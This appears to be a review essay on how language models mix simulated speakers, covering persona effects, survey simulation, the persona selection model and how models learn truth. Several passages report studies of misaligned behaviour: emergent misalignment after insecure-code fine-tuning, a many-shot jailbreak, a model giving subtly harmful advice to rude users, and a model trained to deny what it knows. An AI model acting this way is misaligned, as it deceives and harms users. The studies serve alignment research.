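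Suppose *b* is −4, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and there is no steering. The persona's probability is then 0.02 with no examples, 0.12 after 4, 0.5 after 16, 0.88 after 36 and 0.98 after 64. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds would lower the halfway point from 16 examples to 9. Bigelow and colleagues predicted the halfway points for real personas, and their predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.97.

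That is a harder test than matching the general shape, because many S-shaped curves would fit data that climb from near 0 to near 1. But the formula describes averages over many questions, and Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that the model could pick up within 128 examples. Steering had no clear effect in some other models, such as Phi-4-mini.

Each question in the experiment asked whether a statement was something the model would say, so the answer depends on who is speaking, not on any fact about the world. The experiment is good evidence that examples shift the weights on speakers roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but it doesn't test whether the examples also shift the model's view of anything else.

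### Opinions move more than facts

If a persona works by changing the weights on different simulated authors, it should change an answer only to the extent that people like the persona answer differently from everyone else. People disagree more about loyalty and authority than about chemistry, so personas should affect answers to moral questions more than answers to factual ones.

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) gave 15 models a standard moral psychology questionnaire. The models rated 30 items from 0 to 5 while playing each of 100 personas, and repeated every rating ten times. The average rating for an item typically varied across personas with a standard deviation of 0.66 to 1.04 points, depending on the model. Repeated ratings by the same persona varied much less, with a standard deviation of about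 0.3 points in the least consistent models and 0.01 in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The personas made a large difference to the moral ratings. Ratings within a persona varied very little, whereas real people who fit the same short description would disagree with one another. This is partly because the temperature was 0.1, at which models nearly always choose the most probable rating. For five OpenAI models, Costa and colleagues also calculated the spread from the next-token probabilities, and it grew quickly as the temperature rose.

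Factual answers can be much harder to move. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave Llama 3.2 1B about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They changed one word in the instructions to produce 16 identities, such as "good student", "dumb student" and "Asian student". The correct answer's average probability was 0.0027, or about a quarter of a percentage point, lower for students with negative descriptions than for those with positive ones, a statistically clear difference. The contrast with Costa and colleagues' results supports the prediction but doesn't prove it, because a single word is weaker evidence than a full persona description and this model is far smaller than most of those they tested.

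The broadest test of accuracy is *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tried many personas on nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered 21,575 questions, divided into 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. With expert personas, accuracy improved or showed no significant change in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B had the best result, improving on 37% of tasks when the prompt named an expert in the question's particular field, such as ancient history. With even narrower experts, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

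Personas with little knowledge are more revealing. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level, and found that each step up raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, or about 3.5 points over the whole range. Someone who left school after the primary years would mostly be guessing at the law and engineering questions in these tests, so a faithful simulation of that person should have scored far lower. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy followed the expected order of education in 51 to 88% of tasks, but the Qwen models mostly showed no significant pattern.

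The mixture formula alone doesn't explain why the uneducated persona answers so many test questions correctly, and accuracy scores can't distinguish between two possible explanations. The models may still use their own knowledge when playing the persona, because post-training rewarded right answers and a test question still prompts them to give one. Or they may predict poorly what people with little schooling get wrong.

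Some later results are less favourable to expert personas. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that these personas lowered MMLU scores, and lowered them more in models trained more heavily to follow opening instructions. If an expert persona simply made the model put more weight on knowledgeable writers, accuracy should have risen.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared longer conversations with and without a persona in eight models. Personas gave the answers more expert depth but also more unsupported real-world detail, and they reduced strict instruction-following by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. The mixture account would lead us to expect the unsupported detail, because experts write specific names and figures, and an expert persona makes such text more likely without supplying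 the facts behind it.

### Confidence depends on the speaker

A persona can change a model's stated confidence without much changing its accuracy. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to estimate how many of ten science questions they could answer correctly. The models answered the questions in a separate prompt. All three gave higher estimates when playing an expert and lower ones when playing a layman, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

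Xu and colleagues also tried 11 personas defined by race, gender or age. Llama 3 and Claude 3 underestimated their scores with all of them, and more so as a woman than as a man. Their accuracy again changed little. GPT-4o's estimates were nearly the same across these personas.

Experts speak with more confidence than laymen, so the higher estimates are consistent with the model predicting how an expert talks. But real experts are also right more often, whereas the persona raised the model's estimates of its performance without changing the performance itself.

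Not every description has this effect. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found little difference in stated confidence between prompts that began "You are a confident GPT" and "You are a cautious GPT".

A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who gave it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer to an MMLU question in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model whether it was correct. Across six tuned models, the probability of "true" was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The gap was 18.1 points when the models stated their confidence as a percentage, and 26.8 points when they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to a number.

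Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. Some of it could be a sensible inference, because an assistant's answers are normally right more often than a random option. The experiment removed that advantage by putting each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, though three were wrong. People also tend to stand by an answer they have just given, and a model that predicts dialogue would learn this habit whether or not the answers were right. A credence should depend on who gave an answer only as far as the source is evidence that the answer is true.

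### Details that should not matter

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that accuracy changed when the prompt gave the model a name or a favourite colour, even though a person's favourite colour is no evidence about chemistry, for example, and almost none about whether they know chemistry. For each task, they compared the worst result from 12 names or six colours with the result without a persona. The difference was significant in 14 to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points.

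Choosing the worst of 12 names exaggerates the effect of a typical name, but a separate analysis of all the names and colours also found significant average drops. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Telling a model that irrelevant traits should not affect its answers helped only the models with at least 70 billion parameters.

A defender of the mixture account could reply that children tend to write the pages that mention a favourite colour before a chemistry problem. That may be true, but it explains little unless it also predicts something new, such as which colours should hurt performance most.

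The order of the answers can also distort the probabilities. Poonia and Jain cite a finding by Li and Gao that GPT-2 models consistently favour the first option in multiple-choice questions. Moving the correct answer from A to B doesn't change the likely author or the facts, so a preference for A reflects how the model handles the format. This preference can make a single probability misleading, but it may cancel out when researchers compare two personas with the options in the same order.

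Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, varied 57 personal attributes, such as tolerance of risk, one at a time and measured the change in the log odds between two answers. They tested seven pairs of models, each with a base version and a trained version of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one pair, OLMo-3, their main result also held when they reversed the order of the answers.

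Wording mattered more. In six trained models, Zhou and colleagues used the persona effects measured with one wording to predict the effects with another. In every model, a rule fitted to the second wording predicted those effects better. If "I enjoy taking risks" and "my tolerance for risk is high" simply described the same group of people, effects measured with one should have predicted effects with the other more accurately.

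Another result from Zhou and colleagues is closer to what the mixture account predicts. When they put a trait into a full personal profile, its effect in base models fell to between 2 and 10% of its effect alone. On this account, a detailed profile already narrows down the author, so one more fact should add little. But the length of the profile or the position of the trait could also explain the drop, and the experiment didn't separate these causes.

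### Do simulated populations match real ones?

If a model has learned how different people speak, a suitable mixture of its personas should reproduce the spread of opinion in a real population. The first difficulty is giving the model enough evidence to identify a speaker. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) supplied this evidence with life stories instead of lists of traits such as age, race and income. They prompted a base model with "Tell me about yourself", collected about 10,000 replies, and put one before each set of survey questions.

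Moon and colleagues then estimated each backstory's likely demographics and matched the backstories to respondents to Pew Research Center surveys. The distribution of simulated answers was up to 18% closer to the real one than with earlier methods. Moon and colleagues prefer base models because they find tuned models give short, evasive life stories and overly positive answers. *User Simulation via Language Models*, a Berkeley dissertation, similarly attributes many reported failures of simulated people to asking an assistant to play them.

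*Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B on 20 questions from three Pew surveys. It measured the gap between simulated and real answers by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move along the answer scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The table gives the best result for each method and the distance for a human baseline.

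| Survey | Demographic list | Backstory | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical and food issues | 0.235 | 0.147 | 0.057 |
| Political typology | 0.346 | 0.218 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement | 0.180 | 0.139 | 0.081 |

Backstories closed between 41% and 50% of the gap between the demographic lists and the human baseline. On a measure of the correlations between answers, they closed 61% of the gap for the first survey but only about 23% for the other two. These correlations matter for the mixture account because a real speaker's answer to one question should help predict their answer to the next.

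These experiments mainly test whether the model can predict how each kind of person answers. They don't test the model's own mixture weights, because the researchers set the weights themselves by matching the backstories to Pew's respondents. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the weights from data about the target population, and reports better alignment and diversity than competing methods. Pretraining targeted the people who wrote the training text, not American adults, so the need to supply weights isn't a failure of pretraining. But when the weights are supplied, a good match to a survey can't show that the model's own weights were already right.

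Comparing groups is a stricter test of the individual speakers. Zhou and colleagues checked whether models could identify which of two groups in American surveys was more inclined towards an answer. The models were right only 57 to 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Two halves of the human sample agreed on which group it was 95% of the time, so noise in the surveys explains little of the shortfall.

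Responding strongly to personas did not guarantee accuracy either. In six of eight comparisons, the trained version of a model reacted more to personas than the untrained version but matched people's answers less well. Adjusting the temperature removed nearly all of this disadvantage, which suggests that the trained models' probabilities were mostly just too extreme. The adjustment could not correct the direction of the group differences, because temperature never changes which of two probabilities is larger.

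### Is a shift a change of belief?

Suppose a prompt raises the probability of "Yes" to the question about the lakes from 0.3 to 0.8. If it did this by introducing a ten-year-old, the effect should disappear when somebody else speaks. We could test this by letting the child answer and then adding "The geography teacher corrected the answer to". If the model now strongly predicts "No", its information about the lakes is still available, and the first shift reflected how the child would answer. A prompt with a false table of depths might instead change both the child's answer and the teacher's.

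A shift that persists across speakers is better evidence that what the model treats as true has changed, but it isn't conclusive. The text might have led the model to predict a story set in a world where Tanganyika is deeper, and every character in that story would agree. Measurements inside the model can help tell these cases apart. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that persona prompts changed what models said but had little effect on their internal representation of truth.

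A probability that stays the same across personas is just as hard to interpret. A model that gives "Paris" as the capital of France under every persona may have a firm credence, or it may only have learned that nearly everyone writes "Paris". Questions that people disagree about distinguish these possibilities better, but personas also affect the answers to those questions most.

Stated confidence gives a clearer result. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the same model estimated a higher score for itself when playing an expert than when playing a layman, but it did about equally well in both roles. At most one of those estimates could be the model's own expectation of its score, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

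## Does training a model as an assistant leave a single speaker?

A chatbot's replies seem to come from one speaker, although the underlying model learned to predict millions of writers. If post-training leaves only that speaker, a chat model's probabilities describe one character, and the weights on other authors no longer matter. The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in February 2026, implies that this is only partly true.

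### Training as evidence about a character

On their account, pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about the Assistant. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative, for instance. Each post-training example then acts as evidence about which hypothesis is right. If developers train the model to give response *y* to prompt *x*, then for each hypothesis *h*,

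new weight of *h* ∝ old weight of *h* × P(*y* | *x*, *h*).

Training changes the weights on possible authors by the same rule as a page of text does. But training does so by changing the model's parameters, so the new weights carry over to every later conversation.

Training a model as an assistant narrows the distribution over speakers but does not reduce it to one. Marks and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the Assistant is a single persona that stays the same in every context, and a conversation can shift the distribution again. For example, in a many-shot jailbreak, a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests. On this account, the examples work because they are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant agrees to everything.

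Some of the evidence for the account is behavioural. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded either response, whereas pretraining text contains many people describing their ancestry and clothes. But these examples mainly show where the phrases come from, since a model could reuse them without having inferred anything about a speaker. Changes in behaviour that spread far beyond the training examples are a better test.

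### Why insecure code might imply a bad character

The best-known change of this kind is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports their rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

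A shift in the inferred speaker would produce both results. Someone who slips security holes into code unasked is more likely than most people to be malicious, and a malicious person gives bad answers on other subjects too. Someone who supplies insecure code for a security course is only being helpful.

In the online discussion of the essay by Marks and colleagues, a critic objected that this theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. The critic argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so the theory would also have seemed to succeed if the model had stayed harmless. The reply was that the training examples don't resemble ordinary carelessness, because the model fills in only a few lines and those lines always contain a vulnerability.

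Consistently insecure answers can make malice the more likely explanation even if malicious assistants are initially rare. Suppose careless assistants are initially 99 times as likely as malicious ones, and that careless ones give insecure answers 30% of the time and malicious ones 90%. Each insecure answer then triples the odds of malice, so five in a row raise them from 1 to 99 to 243 to 99. But I chose those percentages to make the point, and with others carelessness would remain more likely, so the critic is right that predictions made in advance would be more convincing.

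In another result, a model trained to use archaic bird names began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example giving the number of US states as 38. The critic conceded that this result is harder to explain either way.

### Asking for the bad behaviour in advance

If training on bad examples causes broad misalignment because the examples are evidence about the speaker, a prompt that gives another explanation for them should prevent it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, then testing the models without it. They used three datasets that normally cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The instruction almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases, but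 the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors failed.

An assistant told to be evil would probably write bad code whatever its usual character, so P(*y* | *x*, *h*) is about the same for every hypothesis *h*, and their weights hardly change.

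Tan and colleagues suggest a simpler mechanism: the instruction makes the response less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change. If the instruction raises a response's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the training penalty falls from 4.6 to 0.7. This explanation doesn't need an inferred speaker. It also covers another of their experiments, in which the training responses were in Spanish and in capital letters. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but went on answering in English. Inoculation therefore supports the idea that context changes what a model learns from an example, but it is weaker evidence that the model is revising its view of a character. Neither explanation accounts for the finding that the prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models.

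### What changes inside a misaligned model

Researchers have looked for the inferred speaker in models' activations. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues, who found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity that also appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature increased misaligned behaviour, and weakening it reduced that behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Misalignment training also suppressed features connected with being an assistant.

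Nadaf's experiment is a more direct test. Nadaf recorded how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activations on identical responses differed when the prompt presented the speaker as reckless rather than cautious. Removing those differences throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

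This is good evidence that a representation of the speaker helps produce the misalignment, though removing that representation also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original contrast in the models' answers. The models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the educational version.

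The new speaker isn't always coherent, either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each model whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave many harmful answers. A deceitful villain would also claim to be harmless, but if a villain persona could explain both answers, neither is much evidence for one.

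*Persona selection* suggests that training changes the weights on characters the model already has. Training can also change the characters' habits, which are the other part of the mixture formula. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people, 100 of which showed a helpful character giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The Assistant then did the same in 16% of conversations with rude users and never with polite ones. It picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it. The researchers say these results may conflict with the persona selection model, since the stories contain no AI. One explanation is that the stories changed the model's predictions about helpful characters in general, including the Assistant.

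*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning can also blur the differences between characters. When misaligned models answered questionnaires in various roles, they gave more extreme ratings and were less consistent within each role. Shifting weight from one intact character to another would not explain these results.

### Where the Assistant lies among other characters

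Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how the Assistant relates to other personas by having three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts for each role. Lu and colleagues discarded answers that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations over the rest, which gave each role a position in the model's activation space. They located each model's default behaviour in that space in the same way.

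Lu and colleagues then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant lay near the consultants' end, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. It was much nearer the middle on the next nine directions. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default Assistant's position and the average role's, and this axis closely matched the main direction.

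Pushing the activations away from the Assistant made the models more likely to identify as the character they were playing. When Qwen 3 32B was prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said Alibaba had developed it. After a moderate push, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

Part of the axis seems to come from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the Assistant end, the models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often as people with a religious purpose. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that persona directions from early in pretraining could still steer a model after post-training.

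A model's position also shifts in ordinary use. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted a model's position fairly well. That fits a mixture whose weights respond to the text, although the weights in a strictly Bayesian mixture would also depend on everything earlier in the conversation. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties a model to the Assistant.

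### The Assistant as a reference point

The Assistant may keep a privileged role even when the model is speaking as another character. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then read the summaries, both in each persona and as the plain Assistant, and answered whether it had written them. The probability of "Me" was highest when the reader and writer were the same persona, averaging 0.78. When reading as the Assistant, the model gave "Me" a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's.

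G. looked for a rule that would predict these answers from how uncertain the model was about each next token as it read. Comparing the reader's uncertainty with the writer's worked when the reader was the Assistant or something close to it, but failed for distinctive readers such as the pirate. For distinctive readers, the best predictor was how much less uncertain the reader was than the Assistant would have been on the same text.

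To check whether any other persona could serve as the reference, G. used each of the other 22 in the Assistant's place. The Assistant was among the best three references for seven of the eight most distinctive readers, and no other persona did as well for that group. But it ranked 15th or lower out of 23 for readers similar to itself.

G. suggests that the model weighs two hypotheses about who wrote the text, the current persona or the Assistant. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, and the study did not test this mechanism directly. If the suggestion is right, post-training leaves many possible speakers and makes the Assistant the standard alternative to each of the others.

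### Is there anything behind the Assistant?

The persona selection model leaves open whether the Assistant accounts for everything a chatbot does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the underlying model is a masked agent that has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to serve them. This agent is often drawn as an alien creature called a shoggoth. At the other extreme, the underlying model is like an operating system that has no goals and runs the Assistant as a neutral simulation.

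Between these extremes, post-training might add a simple router that selects which persona speaks. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's "I don't know" would be sincere, even though the model has the information. Alternatively, another persona might be playing the Assistant, or the model might be continuing a story in which the Assistant eventually turns bad without ever having planned to.

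Outside a chat, trained models still behave much like base models. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. This is evidence against a strong version of the masked agent, which would have goals in every setting.

A coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues complicates the answer. They wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, and cut the message off just before the result. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, it consistently gave a higher probability to the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each result about 50%.

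The user was speaking, so a pure prediction of the user's text should not have depended on the Assistant's preferences. But each view can explain why it did. The masked agent may share those preferences, the story may be one where things go well for the Assistant, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the simulation of other speakers.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls the theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behaviour. One commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues defended the operating-system view, while another argued that reinforcement learning is breaking down the distinction between the Assistant and the model.

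The dispute is mostly about goals, and a system without goals could still contain information. Marks and colleagues compare a chatbot's mistakes to a character in a novel saying that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Marks and colleagues attribute a chatbot's miscounting of the letters in "strawberry" to a gap in what the underlying model has learned. So even if only the Assistant has goals, what the model has learned is distinct from what the Assistant is supposed to believe.

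### How much of the mixture remains?

We can still write a chat model's output as a mixture. *R²A* (2026) does so by averaging over possible persona states, but notes that the model need not have separate parts for choosing a persona and for speaking as one. As with base models, being able to write the output this way proves little about whether there is more than one speaker.

There is better evidence that the weight a model gives each speaker still changes as it reads. G. had Llama 3.1 70B answer a question as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then gave it each answer to read under an ordinary assistant prompt. At first the text was two to three times as surprising as under the matching role prompt, but the gap narrowed over the next several dozen tokens. We would expect this if the model began with most of its weight on the Assistant and gradually moved it to the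 character.

Assistant training changes what the weights on different speakers mean, however. In a base model, a weight of 0.7 on careless writers is correct if careless writers produce 70% of such pages. The Assistant's replies have no such population of authors to match, because developers decide what the Assistant should be like as they train it. Reinforcement learning also rewards the model for giving chosen answers rather than for matching how often each answer occurs. A chat model's probabilities can therefore still depend on a mixture of speakers, but the weights in that mixture need not be an accurate forecast of who is speaking.

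The mixture matters most when a prompt invites another character or a conversation drifts. When the default Assistant answers a plain factual question, most of the remaining versions of it would presumably try to give the true answer, so differences between speakers should explain less of the spread of probability across answers. The probability of the Assistant's answer is therefore a natural candidate for the model's own credence, but training on rewards may have made it too extreme.

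## How can a model trained on true and false writing learn which is true?

The Assistant can answer truthfully only if the model can tell which answers are true. The pretraining text contains both sides of many disagreements, and the loss doesn't depend on which side was right. A model might still learn the difference, because even facts that nobody expected affect what people write, and because true sentences tend to appear near other true sentences.

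### Predicting what the world decides

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) starts from the fact that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. To write "8,633, 89, 97", the author only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first, so it has to factor that number to predict the rest.

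Much factual writing is similar. The results section of a scientific paper reports measurements that its authors did not choose, and a news story may report something that nobody foresaw. If an article quotes six pundits who all expect the mayor to be re-elected, their average opinion may be a poor guide to the sentence announcing the result, and information about the town's voters would be a better one.

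Knowing the right answer can even help predict a mistake. A pupil who forgets to carry the one will write 15 + 17 = 22, and a model can predict this by working out the sum without the carry.

Some commenters replied that the essay's title overstates its argument. The argument shows that the training task is prediction, but a network trained on it need not work as an ideal predictor would. Others disputed the essay's claim that the task is harder than being human. Yudkowsky endorsed a modest reading, that nothing in the task guarantees a model will stop at human competence.

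The argument gives good reason to expect training to push models towards representing facts, but only facts that affect some of the text. If every writer repeats a myth, and no measurement or event in the training data depends on whether it is true, representing the truth does not help a model predict the text. The argument also does not show that a model will state the facts it represents, since the loss rewards predicting writers' mistakes too.

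### Truthful writers as a group

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a model sorts conflicting claims by grouping authors. No author is right about everything, but those who are reliable on one subject are often reliable on others, and their writing may share features such as a formal style. A model that groups these authors has learned what Joshi and colleagues call a truthful persona. It can then predict that an author in the group will be truthful on a subject that the author has never written about.

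If such a persona controls a model's answers, training the model to be truthful about some subjects should make it more truthful about unrelated ones. Joshi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular falsehoods. They then tested it on the other 164 questions and on 83 from a separate collection of misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

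| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 | 54 |
| Truthful answers | 74 | 58 | 59 |
| Untruthful answers | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| Ordinary trivia | 24 | 15 | 45 |

Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality gives a model no information about the climate, so the improvement must have come from something more general than the individual facts. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help. Fine-tuning on 20% of the dataset worked as well as using 80%, which suggests the training brought out something the model already had.

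The model may have learned to reject whatever a question assumes, rather than to adopt a persona. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a habit of rejecting assumptions would also carry over to new subjects. On the other misconceptions, the rise from 54% to 59% was well within the margin of error, but the fall to 31% was not.

Joshi and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict whether Alpaca would answer a question truthfully, using only its activations on the question. The best probe scored about 65%, better than chance, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They think the probe detected the question's style or its false assumptions. The result fits the idea that the model infers a kind of speaker before it answers, but it isn't evidence that the model has checked any facts.

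### Two camps of arithmetic authors

To test whether the persona comes from the structure of the training data, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on equations signed by invented authors. Each arithmetic operator had two possible meanings, and the researchers chose one at random to call true. For example, if an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 would give a true result of 5 and a false result of 1.

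In one version of the data, two authors used the true meaning of all four operators at least 80% of the time, and a third did so at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each of the three authors was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap between them. Both versions had four more authors who used only three of the operators. The researchers checked what the network predicted these four would write with the remaining operator.

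When the data contained a group of truthful authors, the network predicted that an author who was truthful about three operators would be truthful about the fourth, and that an untruthful author would stay untruthful. Without the group, it predicted false answers from the most truthful of the four authors, because the author with the most similar record was wrong about that operator.

Probes on the network trained with the truthful group recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79%, whichever author was writing. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation recovered it less than 50% of the time. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the author. If so, a network can compute the true answer and still predict a false one.

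But the experiment shows only how a model can learn that authors fall into groups, not how it could learn which group to believe. Nothing in the equations identifies the truthful authors as right. The researchers assigned the true meanings at random, so if the labels had been swapped, the same network would have learned an untruthful persona.

### Why true sentences keep company

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe how a model could learn which statements are true without clues from authors or style. They assume that true statements tend to occur near true ones, and false statements near false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely than usual after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that recognises the hoax claim as false can therefore better predict the flat-Earth claim.

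The simplest training data are four-token sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ and random otherwise. If there are many possible attributes, a random one is rarely correct, so the first pair almost always shows whether the attributes in that sequence are correct or random.

Suppose ρ is 0.8. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first pair should give the second subject's correct attribute a probability of about 0.8. If it uses the first pair, it can raise this to nearly 1 after a true pair and spread its probability evenly over all attributes after a false one. The average loss then falls by

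−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50.

With many attributes, the saving is the entropy of ρ, which falls from a maximum of 0.69 at ρ = 0.5 to 0.06 at ρ = 0.99. Even when false text is rare, a model gains a little by detecting it.

### How one layer can detect a falsehood

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a very small transformer learns which writing is true. Transformers are the type of network behind most current language models. Their attention layers combine information from earlier tokens into a vector, a list of numbers from which the network predicts the next token. The small version has one layer, which takes a plain average of the tokens' contributions. A normalisation step then rescales the vector to a fixed length.

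In the trained network, "France" contributes its correct attribute, "Paris", and subtracts itself. "Paris" contributes the subject it belongs to, "France", and also subtracts itself. If all these contributions are equally strong, a true pair cancels out:

−France + Paris + France − Paris = 0.

A false pair such as "France Rome" does not:

−France + Paris + Italy − Rome ≠ 0.

The network's vector is therefore shorter after a true pair. Normalisation stretches short vectors more than long ones, so it amplifies the prediction of the next subject's correct attribute after a true pair and weakens it after a false one. The effect is like lowering the temperature when the text has been true so far. Normalisation also lets a linear probe separate true sequences from false ones.

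The network learns this in two phases. In a version with 512 subjects and 99% true sequences, it memorised nearly all the facts within 1,000 batches of training, but it then gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 even after a false pair. A probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, and the network's misplaced confidence after false pairs fell at about the same time. This order makes sense because a network can't detect a departure from facts it hasn't yet learned. The second phase came later when false sequences were rarer and never came when there were none.

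### Does this happen in real models?

Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases in small transformers trained on ordinary sentences, paired so that both were true or both false. They also tested Llama 3 8B on sentences about the languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the difference between the model's average activations on true and false sentences to its activations tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences.

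These results show that Llama 3 responds to false text as the theory predicts and that its representation of truth can affect its answers, but not that this representation arose as it did in the small model. The steering test also used only one type of fact. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that steering along a truth direction specific to one domain made models more confident in correct answers, while steering along a general truth direction slightly reduced performance. A model may therefore have a general representation of truth without using it to choose its answers.

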